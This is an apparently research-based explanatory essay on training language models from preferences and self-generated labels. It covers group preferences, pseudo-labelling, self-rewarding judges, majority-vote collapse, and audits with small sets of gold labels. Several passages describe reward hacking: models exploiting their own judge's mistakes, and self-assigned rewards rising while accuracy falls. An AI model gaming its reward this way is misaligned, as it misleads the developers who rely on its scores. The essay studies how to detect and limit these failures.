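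Chidambaram and colleagues use this example to prove that single comparisons cannot identify the groups in general. They propose offering three responses at once. Suppose one group scores short, medium and long responses −2, 0 and 2, and the other scores them 2, 0 and −2. The next table shows how often the whole population would choose each option.

| Options shown | Two opposed groups | Indifferent population |
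|---|---|---|
| Short or long | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Medium or long | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Short, medium or long | 44%, 12%, 44% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Almost nobody in the divided population chooses medium when both extremes are on offer. A 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues shows that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of preferences under four conditions. The number of people must be unlimited, scores must be weighted sums of known features, the options must vary enough, and what people see must be unrelated to what they like.

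Identifying the groups from unlimited data is easier than estimating them well from a real sample. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice, picking a phrase that suited their personality.

| Training method | Opposite 1 (30% of people) | Opposite 2 (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
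| Personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three options improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, but most of the gap to the accuracy reached with known personalities remained. The third personality did slightly worse under both versions of EM-DPO than under a single model.

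Asking each person more than once also helps. If people in the divided population compare a medium reply with a long one, each person picks her group's favourite 88% of the time. If she answered the same question twice independently, she would choose the same reply both times with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. An indifferent person would do so 50% of the time. This comparison requires data that record which answers came from the same person, which anonymous comparisons do not.

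Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons. Pairs of answers from the same person are enough to estimate how much people's scores differ, and the researchers use that estimate to correct DPO approximately. In their simulations, the correction moved DPO towards the responses with the highest average score.

A developer who knows everyone's type can do better still. Suppose one reader of each type judges every pair, and she keeps only the unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of unanimous verdicts that favour response A is

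1 / (1 + e^(−(sum of all the types' score gaps))),

which depends only on the total, and so on the average. For medium against long summaries, the gaps are −3, 1 and 1, which add up to −1. Medium therefore wins only 27% of the unanimous verdicts, and the ranking now agrees with the average scores.

The drawback is that readers all agree on only 9% of these pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of reader, any method that trains the language model directly and reaches the right answer in the limit must discard every pair on which readers disagree. In their test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the average score from 89.6% to 93.9%. But they resampled each pair until the simulated readers agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the labels that would be lost by discarding disagreements.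 They suggest fitting one reward model per type of reader and averaging the scores, which uses all the data.

### Letting the reward model label new comparisons

Even if everyone agreed on which responses were better, a developer might have too few labelled comparisons. Language models can write any number of new response pairs, and a reward model can predict which response in each pair people would prefer. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, using ordinary pseudo-labelling with a confidence threshold of 0.8.

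They started from a mixture of public data sets with about 700,000 labelled pairs and hid most of the labels. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over its four categories. PairRM was already a reward model, so it received no further gold labels.

| Model | Gold labels | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 43,750 | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
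| Gemma, 2 billion | 175,000 | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| PairRM, 0.4 billion | 0 | 58.0% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | – |

With a sixteenth of the labels, Llama recovered 88% of the gap between partial and full labelling. Gemma recovered 76% with a quarter of them. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. These are large gains, but labelling 43,750 comparisons is still a lot of human work. The researchers also warn that a model trained on too few labels may spread its early errors. Starting with more labels can leave little to gain, as it did when Llama was trained on a quarter of them.

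The new labels were also useful for training. A pretrained Gemma model trained with DPO on the self-trained reward model's choices averaged 2.29 on MT-Bench, as graded by GPT-4, compared with 1.76 when trained on choices from the reward model before self-training.

The averages obscure a bias about length. RewardBench's Chat category favours longer responses, while Chat Hard favours simpler ones. PairRM's average rose by twelve points, mainly because its accuracy on safety more than doubled, but its accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. Gemma scored 35.7% on Chat Hard after three rounds, well below chance. Its score was 36.0% before self-training and 37.5% with all the gold labels, so self-training did not cause the failure. Gemma had already learned the wrong rule for those cases from the human comparisons, and its own pseudo-labels did not correct it.

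### A few comparisons from each person

Labels are scarcest when the reward model has to fit one person's preferences. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each user's comparisons with a shared pool of single responses. The model predicts whether each user would like a response and trains on the confident predictions.

The missing zero point is also a problem when responses are judged one at a time. Suppose a reward model scores the better and worse responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and those to another prompt 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, so it would get perfect accuracy on a test of held-out pairs like these. But with a threshold of 50, it would label both responses to the first prompt as good and both responses to the second as bad.

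PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average of the two scores in each labelled pair towards zero, which would give both pairs in the example scores of 0.5 and −0.5. It then uses the user's own comparisons to convert scores into probabilities. After each round, it replaces all the pseudo-labels and retrains the reward model from random weights, so an old pseudo-label remains only if the newly trained model predicts it again.

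On Chatbot Arena, with 25 labelled comparisons from each user in the main training set, PerSPL reached 83.0% accuracy. LoRe, which has the same reward architecture but does not use the pool, reached 81.3%. For new users with 12 comparisons each, PerSPL reached 81.0% and LoRe 78.4%. PerSPL had the highest average in every main test, but its lead over the best alternative was often less than one percentage point. The pool seems to add a little information about each user but not to replace that user's own choices.

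### Models that judge their own answers

Self-training can also use the same model as both judge and learner. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) describes these as models that repeatedly generate their own preference data for DPO. Each round has four steps.

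1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model, with a prompt that asks it to act as a judge, gives each answer a score.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model writes and judges the next round's answers.

With a separate judge whose weights never change, each round optimizes the same objective. The trained model may exploit the judge's mistakes, but a higher average score means it does better by a fixed standard. A self-rewarding model uses the same weights to generate responses and to judge them, so step 4 changes the judge as well. Each round then optimizes the latest judge's objective, and scores from different rounds are no longer comparable.

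Suppose a developer keeps both versions of the model and has each one score the answers of both.

| Answers | Average score from the old judge | Average score from the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| New model's | 6.2 | 7.3 |

The score reported during training rises from 6.0 to 7.3. Most of this is score inflation, since the new judge also scores the old answers a full point higher than the old judge did. By the old judge's standard, the answers improved by only 0.2, and that standard may be wrong too. Uniform inflation doesn't harm training, because each preference pair compares answers scored by the same judge, but it makes the average score useless as a measure of progress.

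If four answers are equally good and the judge slightly favours longer ones, step 3 will pair the longest answer with the shortest. DPO uses only which answer won, so a slight bias gives the same training signal as a strong one. The next round's answers are longer, and training may also strengthen the next judge's bias. Any feature of style that the judge can recognise, such as a confident tone or neat formatting, could spread in the same way.

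Shen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a separate judge. A large model reads a small model's solution to a maths problem and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. The reward rises with the probability of "yes" relative to "no", and is zero below a threshold. For problems with gold labels, they also check the final answer. Compared with training on the answer check alone, adding the judge's rewards on unlabelled problems improved models with fewer than a billion parameters by 5 to 10 points, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model by about 1.5 points. The answer check also helped stabilise training on the judge's rewards.

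Different prompts for the judge could be compared before training because GSM8K has known answers. On a scale where a check against the known answer scores 100, Qwen3-8B scored 88.0 as a yes-or-no judge but only 74.5 when it worked from a rubric. A developer training a model to write essays would have no answer key for choosing between the two prompts.

### Why a wrong preference is hard to detect

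When a reward model disagrees with a person's choice, the disagreement may not prove an error, whereas anyone can confirm that a sum is wrong by recalculating it. If every pair of replies differs by one point of reward, even a perfect reward model will predict only 73% of people's choices, because the Bradley–Terry model expects people to choose the lower-scoring reply the other 27% of the time. A developer therefore cannot tell from one disagreement whether the model is wrong, the person chose carelessly, or the model and the person reflect the preferences of different groups.

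Wrong preferences are also harder to detect from the model's own output. Wrong answers to a sum may scatter over many numbers, so low agreement can be a warning. But a comparison has only one wrong answer, so all mistaken votes agree. Labels that follow a simple rule, such as "longer is better", are also easy to predict from one another, so the coherence methods in the previous section could favour them.

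Accuracy on held-out comparisons may not reveal that a reward model has learned a rule such as preferring the longer reply. If the longer reply is better in three cases out of four, a model that scores only length will be 75% accurate. Chidambaram and colleagues' models scored between 70% and 78% on the opinion polls, even when trained with the true groups. The length-only model would look just as good until a language model trained on its scores began to write long, bad replies, which are rare among the labelled comparisons.

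## Detecting and limiting drift with few true labels

Detecting drift takes few gold labels, because 200 labels on randomly chosen examples are enough to estimate accuracy to within about five percentage points. Preventing drift is harder, since most changes to the training settings only delayed a collapse in experiments. Checks that did not use the vote raised accuracy, but these checks are sometimes wrong too.

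### Metrics that rise either way

Likelihood, confidence, agreement and self-assigned reward can all rise while a model's accuracy falls, because none of them depends on the correct answers. For example, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1 even when that answer is wrong.

Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on maths problems, using majority votes as the reward in one run and self-certainty in the other. In both runs the reward rose while performance got worse. According to Wang and colleagues, identifying a wrong answer that has a decisive majority generally requires outside supervision.

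### Warning signs and false alarms

Some changes in a model's output do suggest drift, though each can have an innocent cause.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | Drift it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls quickly | The model is right more often and more confident | Varied answers that are all wrong |
| Outputs become very short or repetitive | The task calls for short or formulaic answers | Wrong answers of normal length |
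| Unrelated questions get the same answer | There are few possible answers, as with yes-or-no questions | A different wrong answer to each question |
| Independently trained models disagree | Several answers are acceptable | Mistakes that the models share |

Entropy is a weak signal of drift. He et al. found that majority-vote training lowered entropy faster than gold-label training, and that this accompanied better early performance. In both the Qwen and Llama families, a base model started with higher entropy than a fine-tuned relative but collapsed sooner.

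A sudden jump in the reward is also an ambiguous sign of collapse. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on science problems, the majority-vote reward rose sharply just before performance fell. But the reward also climbed quickly to nearly 1 when He and colleagues trained on 32 problems, and that run did not collapse.

Identical answers to unrelated questions are strong evidence of collapse. If 0 rises from 2% to 30% of a model's answers to varied maths problems, collapse is by far the most likely reason.

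Disagreement between two models sets a minimum on their errors. If they give different answers to 20% of questions that have one right answer each, at least one model is wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. Models that usually agree can still have high error rates, because both may give the same wrong answer. Two copies of one pretrained model will probably start with many of the same wrong majority answers, and even models from different companies often share mistakes, as the panels of judges did.

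### What 200 gold labels can measure

An audit draws a random sample of examples, gets gold labels for them and compares those labels with the model's. If the measured accuracy is a on n examples, the 95% interval is approximately

a ± 1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n).

With 200 labels and a measured accuracy of 85%, the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 90%, or 4.9 points either way. Halving its width takes 800 labels. The size of the archive hardly affects the width as long as the archive is much larger than the sample.

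A smaller audit can catch a collapse. With 50 labels, a measured accuracy of 40% is uncertain by 14 points either way, and one of 5% by about 6, so a fall from 40% to 5% is unmistakable. Gradual drift is harder to detect. If measured accuracy falls from 85% to 79% between two audits of 200 different examples each, the difference is uncertain by 7.5 points either way, so the fall could be due to chance.

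Auditing both versions of the model on the same 200 examples is more sensitive. Suppose the new version gets 16 answers wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 4 of the old one's mistakes. Accuracy again falls by 6 points, but the examples that both versions got right or both got wrong add no noise to the comparison, so the uncertainty is only 4.3 points either way.

Random samples easily miss mistakes in small groups. If the newsletters about server discounts make up 1% of the administrator's archive, a sample of 200 will typically contain about two of them, and has a 13% chance of containing none. She could instead take a separate random sample from each group that worries her, then weight each group's accuracy by its share of the archive.

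Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the reliability of the feedback separately from the model's ability. A developer could audit the targets that the model trains on separately from its answers to new questions. The targets may start to go wrong before the answers do, while the model is still benefiting from earlier training.

### Correcting an estimate with prediction-powered inference

An audit can also correct a figure that the developer calculated from pseudo-labels. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It uses the model's predictions on many examples and the gold labels on a few to estimate the average error of those predictions:

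corrected estimate = average pseudo-label + average of (gold label − pseudo-label) in the audit.

Suppose 70% of 10,000 outputs have the pseudo-label "acceptable", and the developer gets gold labels for another 200 outputs from the same source. In 25 of the 200, the pseudo-label is "acceptable" and the gold label is "unacceptable", and in 5 the reverse is true. The pseudo-labels are 85% accurate, but they overstate the share of acceptable outputs by (25 − 5)/200, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 60%.

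Its standard error combines the uncertainty from both samples:

√(0.21/10,000 + 0.14/200) = 0.027.

Here 0.21 is the variance of the pseudo-labels, and 0.14 is the variance of the differences between gold labels and pseudo-labels. The 95% interval therefore extends 5.3 points either side of the estimate. The audit accounts for 97% of the squared error, so pseudo-labelling a million more outputs would barely narrow the interval.

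The 200 gold labels alone would give an interval of 6.8 points either way, and matching the 5.3 points without pseudo-labels would take about 330 gold labels. This gain depends on the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. If the overcount stayed the same but the pseudo-labels disagreed with the gold labels on more than about a quarter of the audit, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the gold labels alone. A refinement multiplies the pseudo-labels by a weight chosen from the data, and this weight falls towards zero when the pseudo-labels are uninformative.

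Drift does not bias the corrected estimate, because the audit measures the current error. But the overcount may change as training continues, so a correction from an earlier round may no longer apply.

### Keeping the audit out of training

The correction works only if the model makes mistakes on the audit examples as often as it does elsewhere. If the model has trained on those examples' gold labels, it may reproduce all 200 of them. The measured overcount would then be zero, and the developer would report 70%, with an interval of less than one point either way, when the true figure was 60%.

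Using an audit to choose between versions of a model also tends to inflate the chosen version's score. Suppose a developer compares 20 checkpoints on the same 200 labelled examples, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and keeps the one that scores highest. If the sampling errors were independent, the winner would score nearly 90% on average. In practice the bias is smaller, because the checkpoints share the same examples and make many of the same mistakes, but she should still measure the final accuracy on fresh labels.

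If an audit question is also in the unlabelled training set, self-training makes the model more confident in its answer, right or wrong, even if the model never sees the gold label. The developer should sample audit questions from the training set to estimate how accurate its targets are, and from outside it to estimate how the model will do on new questions.

### Safeguards during training

Frozen teachers, KL penalties and small training sets restrict how the model changes, but they provide no information about which changes are right. Gold labels provide that information, whether they are used for early stopping or included in the training data.

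A frozen teacher provides the same targets throughout training, so the student cannot increase its reward by changing them. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and fresh majority labels on about 14,000 maths problems and reports average accuracy on six maths and science benchmarks.

| Source of training labels | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.0% | 19.2% |
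| Fresh majority votes | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| Majority votes fixed in advance | 43.1% | 32.8% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 35.8% |
| Gold labels | 51.4% | 39.6% |

Fixing the labels helped slightly here, but on a set of synthetic problems it scored 41.4%, against 41.8% with fresh votes. RESTRAIN gained much more. It gives some weight to every answer that the model produces, penalises all the rollouts when no answer has enough votes, and makes smaller updates on problems where the original model was inconsistent. Yu and colleagues found that calculating each problem's weight once, from the frozen original model, worked better than updating it during training. But a problem with a decisive wrong majority still gets a large weight, so the method does not remove the failure that Wang and colleagues describe.

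He et al. show that fixed rewards alone do not prevent collapse. They generated eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, scored them once by majority vote and made 1,024 updates with those scores. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems dropped to zero. The test was deliberately extreme because the model kept training on old rollouts. A slowly updated teacher is a compromise between fixed and fresh targets. In image classifiers, averaged teachers smoothed out temporary mistakes but kept persistent ones.

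The evidence for a KL penalty is weak. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) likewise finds no theoretical reason why the penalty would prevent collapse. The penalty may still help with other kinds of instability, because *When Self-Belief Misleads* reports that a small Phi model tended to collapse without it even under GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

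Tuning other settings also mostly delayed collapse. In the same majority-vote runs, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer than 1.0 did but lowered the best accuracy. Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the labels unstable.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* had more success with a bonus that encourages the model to explore different answers. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, about half of which had wrong majority answers at the start. GRPO normalises the rewards for each problem by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. The model did not collapse when the bonus was added before this normalisation, but it collapsed in every repetition when an equally large bonus was added afterwards. Without a bonus, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 samples fell from 82% to 56%, so training had removed many right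 answers that a better vote might have found.

Those collapses on 128 problems weaken the case for small training sets, which He and colleagues consider safe. In their test, training on 40 competition problems improved accuracy on those problems and on a separate set, while with 17,000 problems accuracy rose and then fell as usual. Ding found that collapse becomes more likely with more training problems, and traces it to a shared direction in which many problems push the model. Removing that direction prevented collapse entirely, and adding it back caused collapse. Ding also describes an opposing effect, in which sharpening on some problems helps on others, so beyond some point more data may do no further harm. The starting answers and the training method probably matter as much as the number of problems.

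Early stopping is simple and works well if the developer has gold labels for validation. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained a model separately on three sets of maths problems, using majority votes as labels. Whichever set it trained on, the model's peak accuracy on held-out competitions was about twice its accuracy before self-training. Longer training could lead to collapse, but a small labelled validation set was enough to find the peak and stop there. Early stopping only preserves the gains from self-training, whereas training on gold labels continued to improve the model gradually beyond the point where self-training peaked.

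Training on some gold labels can correct errors as well as limit them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* studies which problems are most worth labelling. Its "Oracle" strategy substantially reduced collapse on maths and logic problems, with both Qwen3 and Phi models. Judging by its name, the strategy presumably relies on information that a developer would not have when choosing what to label, so the result is better treated as an upper limit. A developer with 300 labels must also decide how many to use for training, because she can't use those labels for the audit.

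### Checks from outside the vote

An anchor can also be a procedure that checks answers. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use a Python interpreter to influence the majority vote.

1. The model samples rollouts for a problem, as in ordinary majority-vote training.
2. A separate language model, the verifier, turns the reasoning in each rollout into a short program.
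3. The interpreter runs the program. The rollout passes if the result matches its final answer.
4. A rollout that passes gets ω votes and any other gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

Suppose six rollouts answer 12 and four answer 15. An ordinary vote picks 12. If one of the six and three of the four pass, and each passing rollout counts as ω = 3 votes, then 12 gets 3 + 5 = 8 votes and 15 gets 9 + 1 = 10, so the pseudo-label changes to 15.

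Liao and colleagues tested five models on three maths benchmarks, and their method beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 cases. Each model's average gain was between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The largest gain was from 15.8% to 20.8%, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, but that competition has only 30 problems. On MATH-500, the same model gained 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2.0 on the hardest. Many of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs, so the improvement in all 15 cases is more convincing than any one gain.

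The interpreter's arithmetic is reliable, but the verifier still writes the program. If the verifier misreads a problem in the same way as the rollout, its program will confirm the wrong answer. The extra votes also cannot help when no rollout contains the right answer.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier without any outside tool. One model alternates between writing solutions and judging them. Majority votes provide the first, noisy labels for training it as a judge, and its judgements then filter out pseudo-labels that look wrong. Its accuracy as a judge rose from about 55% to over 85%, and the method beat other label-free methods by 4.7–5.9% on maths benchmarks. But the verifier shares its weights with the model it checks and learned from that model's votes, so a mistake that most rollouts make could mislead both. The developer would need gold labels to find out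 whether the verifier had really improved.

He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. Finding a solution can take many attempts, but checking one is easy. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles, with each model judging its own solutions. Both became more accurate than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, reward accuracy fell as the model began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge. It later recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Stopping training when reward accuracy first fell would have lost most of that improvement.

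The result depended on the wording of the judging prompt. The smaller base model learned with a strict prompt that told it to check only the given expression and reject anything invalid, but not with a shorter list of checks. An instruction-tuned version of the model learned with both prompts and improved from above 60% accuracy to over 80%. Choosing the right prompt for the base model required a way to measure true accuracy. This is possible in Countdown because a short program can check every solution, but that program also makes a language model judge unnecessary for the task.

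### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also use collapse to estimate which of several base models would gain most from reinforcement learning with gold labels. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the number of majority-vote training steps before reward accuracy falls below 1%. The idea is that a model whose most common answers are mostly right should train for more steps before its errors dominate.

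Across seven models, the step ranged from 34 to 383, and the gain from gold-label training on AIME 2024 ranged from 0.4 to 17.1 points. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A common alternative indicator compares a model's accuracy on one attempt with the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right. Its rank correlation with the gains was 0.85. With only seven models from three families, the difference between the two indicators could easily be due to chance. In another comparison in the paper, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed stable for much longer than the 4-billion version, so larger models do not always collapse later.

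The paper says that this indicator needs no gold labels, but defines it using reward accuracy, which cannot be calculated without the right answers. So although training uses no gold labels, detecting the collapse requires them. The majority-vote reward cannot replace them, because it approached 1 both in the run that collapsed and in the 32-problem run, which stayed accurate.

However, the developer needs true answers for only a random sample of the training problems. By the time of a collapse, nearly all the rollouts for a problem agree, so reward accuracy is close to the share of problems whose majority answer is right. If none of the majority answers is right on 300 randomly chosen problems, she can be 95% confident that this share is below about 1%. A looser threshold of 10% would need only about 30 problems. The diagnostic would then need few labels, and it also takes less computing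 than full training runs. He and colleagues estimate that it takes 1.19 billion generated tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full training.

Ding tried to predict collapse before training, from measurements of how an update on one problem affects the others. The predictions ranked runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they would collapse. As yes-or-no forecasts, the predictions were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.
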